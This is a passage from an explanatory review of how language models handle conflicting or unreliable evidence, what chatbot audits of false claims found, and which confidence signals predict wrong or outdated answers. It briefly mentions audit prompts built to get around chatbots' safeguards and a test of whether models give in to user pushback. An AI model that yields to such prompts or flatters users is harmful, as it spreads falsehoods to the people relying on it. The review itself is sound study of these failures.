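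Detecting conflicts can nevertheless improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered from ten web documents, then received a list of the conflicts in its evidence and answered again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 1 to 2.4 points for three other models. Simply telling the models to pay attention to the evidence produced smaller gains. On questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong. In one of those few cases, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

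### Weighing studies that disagree

An answer can acknowledge that studies conflict but fail to give a conclusion that the evidence supports. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reach such a conclusion. Its November 2026 benchmark has 3,602 questions about relationships such as how a drug affects a gene. Each question comes with two to four abstracts of published studies, so the model doesn't have to find the evidence.

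The questions fall into four categories. In the first, the studies are compatible. In the second, the conflict is only apparent because the studies examined different cells or patients, and each result holds in its own setting. In the third, the conflict is substantive, and nothing in the abstracts explains it. In the fourth, the evidence is insufficient because no abstract addresses the relationship in question. The same distinctions would help with studies of voter ID laws. If one study finds lower turnout under a strict photo-ID law and another finds no effect under a law that accepts utility bills, the conflict may be only apparent.

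An AI agent proposed a category and an answer for each question. Two reviewers with subject knowledge checked these against the abstracts, and the team kept only questions that both approved. For substantive conflicts, the reviewers gave more weight to randomised trials than to preliminary studies, and to direct measurements than to indirect ones, and kept these questions only if one conclusion had clearly better support. For example, studies in rats disagree about whether the heart hormone ANP stimulates or inhibits renin, which helps regulate blood pressure, and the reviewers settled on inhibition.

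The table shows how often models' conclusions matched the approved ones. In this version of the test, the models received each question's category and instructions for handling it. For apparent conflicts, the question also named the relevant cells or patients.

| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Substantive conflict | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 93% | 34% | 100% |
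| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96% | 93% | 19% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | 92% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85% | 82% | 12% | 96% |
| MedGemma-27B | 86% | 81% | 11% | 53% |

All the models did far worse on substantive conflicts than on compatible studies, and medical training did not prevent this. MedGemma, a biomedical model, did no better on these conflicts than Qwen3.5-9B, a general model a third of its size. MedGemma was also much less likely to identify when the evidence was insufficient.

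Zhang and colleagues attribute only 1.5% of the 5,376 answers that failed on substantive conflicts to the model misunderstanding the evidence. In 69%, the model listed the opposing findings without preferring one, although it was instructed to choose. When a randomised trial contradicted preliminary work, models often mentioned the trial among the limitations, whereas the reviewers based their conclusions on it.

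Stronger models commit to a conclusion more often, but they weigh the studies differently from the reviewers. In 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures, at least one study supported its conclusion, but the reviewers chose a different conclusion. Together with its successes, these cases mean that the model reached either the reviewers' conclusion or another with some support in about 62% of substantive conflicts, compared with about 42% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The 34% and 19% in the table therefore measure agreement with particular experts, and the researchers accept that other conclusions can have partial support.

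Several other choices affect the numbers. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with as little as possible, and both might weigh evidence better with more reasoning. The grading was also automatic, and a second model that regraded a sample of answers about substantive conflicts passed 24% of them, compared with 15% for the original grader. Even 24% is far below the pass rates for the other categories.

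The models made a justified choice between the studies in 6% of answers, and in 17% when they were told the category and the rule for handling it. But their agreement with the reviewers rose by less than one point, so pushing a model to choose evidently doesn't teach it which study is more reliable. More answers also gave unsupported reasons or contradicted themselves.

The benchmark would also fail an answer such as "Studies disagree about whether ANP stimulates or inhibits renin", which would get a perfect score from ConflictScore. Which score is right depends on the evidence. If the better studies of voter ID agreed with each other, an answer that only reported disagreement would leave out something useful, but if they didn't, choosing a side would be overconfident. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as quoted in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026),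 favour "positions with the strongest scientific support", which is closer to the biomedical benchmark's approach. The rule is hard to apply when a model cannot identify that position.

### Discounting unreliable sources

Weighing studies requires expertise, but most people know to trust an encyclopedia over fan fiction. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models act on such differences in reliability. The models it tested, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the results may not describe current systems.

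Researchers invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then had GPT-4o write about them in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and unattributed conspiracy tracts. Because the subjects do not exist, a model's answers about them could only be based on these documents. Each document carried a web address or other label showing its supposed source, and the researchers instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

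In one task, the only document with an answer came from an unreliable source, and the models were supposed to reply that they didn't know. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most almost always repeated the unreliable figure. In another task, a reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different numbers. For example, an encyclopedia article gave an invented institute's budget as $11 billion, while a short story gave it as $9.5 billion. The models did much better at this task, which suggests that they can recognise the more reliable source but tend to use an unreliable answer when it is the only one available.

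When asked directly, all the models could identify which sources were more trustworthy. Models trained to reason before answering came closest to acting on that judgement. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better than smaller ones. Performance generally fell when the researchers used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with an invented detail added to each. Both articles in a pair looked like news, so style was a weaker clue to reliability than it was with fan fiction.

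### Chatbots and deliberate falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tests chatbots on falsehoods in circulation. In each of its regular audits, it puts ten such claims to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, an answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

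NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The report attributes both changes to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about the news but exposed them to unreliable pages. The table adds the audits for June (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025) and July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025).

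| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked it | Net score* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 33 |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 55 |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 30 |

*Debunked minus repeated, calculated from the published figures.*

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots refused to answer less often. They debunked more false claims and also repeated more, so their net score hardly changed. But the share of answers that were false rose from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%.

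The "near doubling" also comes from comparing two single months. The rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year, and the chatbots are unlikely to have deteriorated so much in a month. NewsGuard suggests that July's rate was low because there was less breaking news that month. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28%. Figures for individual chatbots are even less certain. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year, but each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Gemini's false answers rose from two to five.

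The choice of prompts can affect the results even more than the month of testing. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. In April, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested four chatbots from two countries with 13 prompts about similar claims and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the disinformation. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts because real users sometimes arrive with assumptions or an agenda. That is a fair reason to include them, but the resulting average doesn't estimate how often someone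 with an honest question gets a false answer.

In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR ran a test with NewsGuard that left out the malicious prompts, and it published the results in August. They asked the six chatbots most used in the United States one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

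An answer counted as a debunking only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

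NPR also found that the AI summaries above search results debunked most of the narratives, but fewer than the chatbots did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Chatbots left the falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than pages of ordinary search results did, while AI summaries did so more often. The test was lenient towards search results, because a page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context.

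The debunking rates of 65% in August 2025 and about 75% in July 2026 are not directly comparable, because the second test used fewer and more popular chatbots, left out the malicious prompts, and covered only foreign propaganda. NewsGuard's audit of July 2025 had also reached 75%, with malicious prompts included. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard's own audit of July 2026, found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China claims in 24% of answers to ordinary English prompts. These tests show that chatbots stopped declining to answer between 2024 and 2025, but not whether they have since become better at rejecting falsehoods.

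Full Fact published a less favourable account in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had been asking several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing a fact check on it. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, most of them about images and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and Grok and ChatGPT also misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv.

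Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so no one can calculate an error rate from its list. It tested the models through developers' interfaces instead of the consumer apps, and two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google reported that when it retested the same claims on its website, the answers consistently debunked them. By then Full Fact had published its fact checks, so the retest was easier than the original test.

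### Whether disagreement itself lowers accuracy

The false claims in these tests are mostly recent, and reliable sources have often written little about them. Recency or thin coverage could each cause errors even without a dispute. To isolate the effect of a dispute, a test would also need undisputed questions about equally recent events with equally thin coverage. The NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact tests contain no such questions, so their failure rates don't measure how many errors the falsehoods themselves cause.

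Some studies do vary the amount of reliable coverage. Lin and Blachez put ten claims to chatbots in two languages, and the rate of false answers rose from 24% in English to 33% in Mandarin. The claims and their age were the same in both languages, but Mandarin sources contain much more Chinese state media. Within each language, chatbots also did worse on claims about Taiwan than on claims about the West. In English, they gave false answers 33% of the time on Taiwan and 15% on the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because few international outlets report Taiwan's local news, but there were only five claims on each subject, and the Taiwan claims may have been harder to refute.

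Full Fact's results from repeating its questions support the same conclusion. After it published its fact checks, every model that had identified the fake Ryanair picture as real gave a correct answer, as did those that had misinterpreted a Green Party campaign video. Other errors persisted, including two Gemini models' identification of a fake photograph of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. There was no comparison group, so some of the corrections could be due to chance variation between answers.

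Alyukov and colleagues attribute such results to data voids, topics on which credible sources have published little. In their test, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, nearly all in response to very specific prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. But those prompts also closely matched the wording of Pravda's stories, which would have made them easier for a search engine to find. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of scarce credible sources from the effect of the matching wording.

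Better sources seem to help more than better reasoning. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models judging claims from stored knowledge alone scored 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each type of verdict equally. Reasoning added 0.06, and giving the models curated evidence helped most. But reputable outlets can be wrong. Talbot and Olson describe a false story from June 2025 that a Chinese military plane had secretly flown to Iran. The Telegraph and an Australian news site had both carried it, and six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. A rule of trusting established newspapers would have made that error more likely.

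The biomedical benchmark gives stronger evidence that conflict between sources matters even when coverage does not vary. Zhang and colleagues supplied a similar number of abstracts for every question, so no model had to search for them or recall them from training. The leading models' agreement with the reviewers still fell from more than 90% when the studies were compatible to 34% or less when they substantively conflicted. Part of that drop reflects the rule that an answer must choose a side. The SMeL Test removes rarity and recency as factors by using invented subjects, and the older models it tested still used sources they could identify as unreliable.

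Only *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) set out to study popularity, change and dispute together. It used facts that had never changed on Wikidata, facts that had changed, and 694 disputed details over which Wikipedia editors had repeatedly undone each other's edits. Three small models were given passages containing an answer and had to repeat that answer. Llama 2 did so for 85% of the unchanged facts and 65% of the disputed ones. The other two models had smaller gaps, of 9 and 14 points. Conflicting versions in the training text may make a model less likely to give the answer in the passage.

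But the team did not match the disputed facts with unchanged ones of equal popularity. They compared popularity with other influences only for facts that change over time, and found that the number of past edits predicted a model's resistance to a passage better than popularity did. They also reported no closed-book accuracy for the disputed facts, because they had no basis for marking one side's answer correct over the other's.

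## Signals that an answer is likely to be wrong

To hold back doubtful answers, a system needs a confidence score that ranks individual answers by how likely they are to be right. This score can come from the answer itself, repeated answers to the same question, the model's internal activity, or information outside the model.

Researchers usually rate a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would get an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model that stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one would get 1 despite being badly calibrated. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions, because right and wrong answers are easier to separate when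 the questions cover both capitals and obscure birth dates than when they cover only obscure birth dates.

### Answer probability, stated confidence and self-evaluation

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to its answer. The model already computes a probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives the day of a birth date a probability of 0.2, the month 0.4 and the year 0.5, the full date has a probability of 0.04, whereas "Canberra" might get 0.98 as the capital of Australia. Longer answers get lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so many systems use an average per token instead. A model can also look less certain than it is when it splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

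Asking a model to rate its confidence in its answer takes one more instruction and a few more tokens. It also works for models such as Claude, whose token probabilities outsiders cannot see. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and other things, such as the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Confidence was usually too high and was seldom the best predictor of errors. On the easier half of the tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10 points of AUROC for proprietary models and 8 for open ones. Picking the best rating after seeing the results probably exaggerates these gains. Effort predicted errors best on tasks that need reasoning, but confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on tasks that need recall. Errors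 of recall were also easier to predict than errors of reasoning.

In self-evaluation, often written P(True), the model receives the question again with its proposed answer, usually alongside some alternatives it has generated, and judges whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it gives to the word "True". This requires another pass through the model, plus generating any alternatives. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured an average AUROC of 0.698 for P(True) across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A score based on the probabilities of whole answers did about as well, at 0.691. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the largest model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

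### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model has not stored a birth date, asking it ten times may produce several different dates. The simplest signal from repetition is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, also takes account of how the other answers are spread. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
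2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model checks.
3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and compute H = −Σ p log p, adding up over all the groups.

Here are ten invented answers about the person in the obituary, using natural logarithms:

| Date given | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1931 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
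| 3 May 1931 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 9 November 1934 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 21 June 1929 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 30 January 1936 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** | **H = 1.47** |

Agreement is 40%. It would still be 40% if the other six answers had formed one group of four and one of two, but the entropy would fall from 1.47 to 1.05. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Here the score is 1.47/2.30, or 0.64.

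Answers are grouped by meaning because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Ten differently worded sentences that all name Canberra would have an entropy of 2.30 if each wording counted separately, but their semantic entropy is 0. The grouping can go wrong when some answers are more specific than others. "12 March 1931" implies "1931", but not the other way round, so if five samples give the full date and five give only the year, the entropy is 0.69 even though the answers don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the method flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service for this reason. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that most systems assign answers to groups one at a time, so the result can depend on the order of the answers, especially when there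 are few samples. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

Semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, at 0.790. It needs no access to the model's internals and no examples of right and wrong answers. But generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and if they all differ, the second model must compare 45 pairs in both directions.

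The method also misses errors that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It detects what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that might change on another attempt. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some datasets the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases in which all samples agreed. The randomness setting matters too, since halving it for the Mistral models in *HACK* (2025) increased the number of false answers they gave with certainty.

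Common misconceptions show the problem clearly, because models can learn them from many documents. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test of such misconceptions, using five samples per question. Wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 versus 0.060), but both averages were so low that the AUROC was only 0.58.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

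A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called a hidden state. To build a classifier, researchers ask the model many questions whose answers they know, record a hidden state each time, and fit a weight for every number in it. The result has the form

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Once the weights exist, the score costs almost nothing, because the model computes h whenever it answers. But building the classifier takes labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer of a closed model has.

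On TruthfulQA, such classifiers scored 0.77 to 0.92 in *The Confidence Manifold*, far above semantic entropy. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives an example of a warning sign that they can detect but sampling would miss. On one mathematics question, all the samples agreed on a wrong answer, but the hidden state resembled those associated with uncertainty.

Classifiers are less reliable on questions unlike those they were trained on. The one in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison averaged 0.687 and did worse when trained on one dataset and tested on another. A classifier trained on trivia may therefore not work for questions about benefit rules.

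### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the process that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or decline. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that appear with a particular concept. One group, the "can't answer" features, makes the model more likely to begin with an apology. In the prompts they examined, the ordinary chat format activated these features by default. Features linked to unfamiliar names strengthened them, and features linked to familiar names and known answers suppressed them.

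The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the features for a known name suppressed the refusal. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can also allow a false answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. Recognising the name was enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model didn't have enough information to supply a correct title.

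This would make questions about facts such as a film star's primary school especially risky. The star's familiar name is likely to suppress the model's refusal to answer, even though the model may not have stored the school. Questions about the person in the obituary are safer because the name does not suppress the refusal.

The evidence comes from case studies of one small model, and some of the interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The experiments show that familiarity influences refusals, but they do not include an AUROC for detecting errors with these features.

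### Document counts, page views and conflicting sources

Models make more errors on rare facts, so a system could look up how many training documents mention the subject and the answer together. The lookup is quick once an index exists, but building one is slow and requires public training text, which rules out most leading models. The test of Pythia-12B also showed that counts are poor predictors of whether a model will get an individual fact right.

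Wikipedia page views are free and can be used with any model, but they measure fame, so they have the same weakness as the familiar-name features. The lack of a Wikipedia page is a more useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

When a system searches for information, disagreement among the pages it retrieves is a sign that its answer may be wrong. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), models checked claims separately against PubMed, Google results and Wikipedia. The models generally gave their verdicts the highest probability when all three sources led to the same verdict and the lowest when all three led to different ones. This method requires extra work to fetch and compare several sources. Disagreement shows that an answer needs checking, but not which source is right. When Liu and colleagues had models reconsider answers that conflicted with some of the evidence, their prompt therefore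 told the models to consider the quality, recency and credibility of the sources, and not simply follow the majority.

### Estimating how often an answer changes

A question's wording often indicates how quickly its answer will go out of date. An answer giving the European Central Bank's interest rate may be out of date within months, unlike one giving the chemical symbol for gold. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tests whether models can estimate how quickly an answer will go out of date. Its dataset, RecencyQA, sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that will never change.

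Llama 3.3 70B assigned the classes by labelling each question 13 times, and the most frequent label became the main one. The dataset also marks 1,121 questions whose rate of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change by the hour during the Games but doesn't change between them. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, and their majority labels matched the dataset's for 76% of them.

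Six other models then chose the class from the question alone. The best, Gemma 3 27B with a few worked examples, matched Llama's label 52% of the time and was within one class of it 79% of the time. People did not always agree with Llama's labels. An error of one class is often acceptable when deciding whether to search, since it matters little whether an answer changes within a day or within a few days.

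The models were worse at adjusting to circumstances. For questions with a variable rate, Piryani and colleagues wrote short descriptions of two situations, each with its own correct class. Gemma was right 47% of the time in one situation and 45% in the other, but got both right for only 15% of questions. If the two results had been independent, it would have got both right for about 21%. Gemma may often have stuck to one class regardless of the situation.

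RecencyQA tests whether models can estimate a rate of change, not whether the estimate predicts errors. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, supply that link for 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. They estimated the probability that an answer had changed since the model's cutoff as

s = 1 − e^(−ρt)

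where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. If a country replaces its transport minister every two years on average, ρ is 0.5. Three months after the cutoff, the chance that the post has changed hands is 12%, and after 18 months it is 53%. The formula uses nothing from the model except its cutoff date, yet it separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.709. That figure covers the 92% of questions whose answers had changed at least once before the cutoff. For the rest, ρ is zero and the formula is no better than chance.

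### Outdated answers that escape the confidence signals

Signals based on doubt give no warning if a model names the former minister every time. In the earlier example, ten times as many documents named the predecessor as the current minister. If the model's probabilities matched this ratio, there would be a 77% chance that at least nine of ten samples named the predecessor. In that case, the entropy would be at most 0.33, compared with 1.47 for the birth date.

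Elbadry and colleagues tested this on six open models with up to 9 billion parameters, asking only about years after each model's cutoff. They measured how well each signal separated facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not. No signal did much better than chance, which is 0.5. Token probability averaged 0.52, semantic entropy averaged 0.54, and three existing kinds of internal classifier, designed to detect correctness or uncertainty, averaged 0.53 to 0.56.

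These averages do not prove that the outdated answers were confident. A small model probably did not know some of the unchanged facts either, and any doubt about those would also pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Elbadry and colleagues found more direct evidence in answers that named someone who had left the post before the model's cutoff. Of these answers, 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer, and a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55%.

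So entropy misses a large share of outdated answers, but it does flag some. In a simulation, the researchers used each signal to choose 20% of the questions to check against an up-to-date database. Random checks would catch about 20% of the outdated answers. Using a correctness classifier caught 29%, entropy at the first token 45%, and the change-rate formula 49%.

A classifier trained specifically to recognise changed facts caught 63%, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the model. The hidden states may reflect such things as how long someone had held a post and how many rivals appear in the training text. They could hardly reflect the changes themselves, which happened after the training text ended. Historical rates of change cannot fully explain the classifier's performance, because it scored 0.905 on the questions where the formula scored 0.709.

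Elbadry and colleagues also asked two models with different cutoffs the same questions about posts whose holders had changed between those dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher warning score at least 97.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the signal is specific to each model. But they had trained each model's classifier on labels based on that model's cutoff, which could explain part of the difference. The classifier also worked less well for rarely mentioned facts. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in Dolma, a public text collection, and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

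*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) found a similar weakness in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with words instead of office-holders. It tested the model on 456 artificial questions, some of which used common words in a special sense that the model had not been given. Across all the questions, disagreement among ten samples, the entropy of the answers and stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62. For common words with a new meaning, disagreement and entropy fell to 0.56 and stated confidence to 0.46. The familiar meaning, like the former minister's name, seems to have been a well-learned answer that no longer applied.

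### Contested questions and false alarms

Entropy can also be high when no answer is clearly wrong. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to whether voter-ID laws lower turnout, and its ten samples split evenly. The entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two options, although the evidence may not justify marking either answer wrong. If the model can answer freely, it may answer all ten times that studies disagree, which gives an entropy of 0. A threshold of 1, which would catch the invented birth dates, could never flag a yes-or-no question.

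Ambiguous questions produce many of these false alarms. "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" has two good answers, granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found that as semantic entropy rose, errors became much more common on clear questions but only slightly more common on ambiguous ones. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem for open questions with several valid answers. In *MAQA* (2024), scores lost more accuracy on questions that called for several answers than on questions that were only ambiguous.

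Contested questions do not reliably raise entropy, though. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", to test whether semantic entropy could pick out those with conflicting evidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. The test used only 100 questions and a model with 8 billion parameters, so it could have missed a modest effect. Another possible explanation is that a model takes the same side every time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives the example of an opinion question that a model answered with one stance in many different wordings. Its token probabilities were spread out, but its answers agreed in meaning.

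A model's stated or computed confidence seems to be lower when people disagree about the answer on some tasks but not on others. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared a low-cost moderation model's confidence with disagreement among people rating the same comments. The AUROC was 0.46. The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters. Breaking the judgement into smaller questions and measuring how much the answers varied gave a much better AUROC of 0.75. By contrast, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that three small models grading students' work stated lower confidence when human graders had disagreed. Claude Haiku's average fell from 0.91 to 0.83, but Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

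Entropy therefore does not reliably show whether a contested question is settled or whether an answer to it is wrong. Comparing retrieved sources is a more direct way to find a dispute, because the disagreement is in the sources.

### Predicting success before answering

If a model could predict from the question alone that it would fail, a system could search or pass the question to a stronger model without generating a bad answer first. Researchers call the estimated probability that the model knows the answer P(IK), for "I know", to distinguish it from P(True), the estimated probability that an answer already given is correct.

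Models can predict with some skill whether they will solve a task, but they are too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that models were also too optimistic about tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, by 38.

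The predictions may also have little to do with the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine tests to compare models' behaviour with their predictions of it, including whether they would give in when a user pushed back. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated only weakly with what they did (r = 0.24). Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well (r = 0.28). The tests did not cover factual recall, but they suggest that a model asked whether it can answer a question may mostly be estimating how hard the question is for any model. That estimate would still be useful for obscure birth dates, which are hard for all models.

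Training can improve the predictions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train small open models to choose correctly between solving a problem and delegating it. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the trained model's choices had a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with at most 0.57 for untrained methods that saw only the question. Semantic entropy reached 0.75 and agreement among samples 0.78, but both needed five full solutions, while the trained model used about 151 tokens to decide. It also solved problems as well as it had before training. By contrast, models trained simply to output the right choice, without explaining it, kept on average only a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science.

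Fewer studies test self-prediction on factual recall, which differs from mathematics. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information that a TruthfulQA question requires and rate their confidence in each item before answering. They answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, but the method took three calls to the model instead of one. The models would also have answered about 69% of the declined questions correctly. Declining at random would have raised that figure to about 87%, so the ratings did better than chance.

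None of these tests identifies questions whose answers are contested or have changed since the model was trained. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates from the question alone whether a model has the knowledge to answer it, and uses benchmarks chosen for their clear-cut answers. A model may well predict that it can name the transport minister because it learned a name in training, even if that minister has since left office.

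### The four example questions compared

The table shows what each signal would probably show for the four questions from the earlier sections. The entries are inferences from the studies above, not measurements. They assume that the model has not stored the birth date and names the previous transport minister.

| Signal | Capital of Australia | Birth date in one obituary | Transport minister after a reshuffle | Whether voter ID lowers turnout |
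|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | High | Low: warns | Often high: misses the error | Varies with wording |
| Stated confidence, before or after answering | High | Lower, but often still too high | Often high: misses the error | Unreliable sign of dispute |
| Self-evaluation, P(True) | Probably "True" | Doubtful: may warn | Probably "True": misses the error | No agreed answer to judge |
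| Agreement and semantic entropy | Entropy near 0 | High entropy: warns | Often low entropy: misses many errors | Low or high, whether or not the answer is sound |
| Classifier for correctness | No warning | May warn | Little better than chance | Lacks agreed labels to learn from |
| Known-name features | Refusal off | Refusal stays on: warns | Refusal probably off | Refusal probably off |
| Classifier for changed facts | No warning | No warning | Warns | Untested |
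| Document count | Very high | One or none: warns | High: misses the error | High, whatever the documents conclude |
| Page views | High | No page: warns | High: misses the error | High |
| Disagreement among retrieved sources | None | Little to compare | Warns if old and new pages both appear | Warns |
| Estimated rate of change | Very low | Zero | High enough to warn | Little help |

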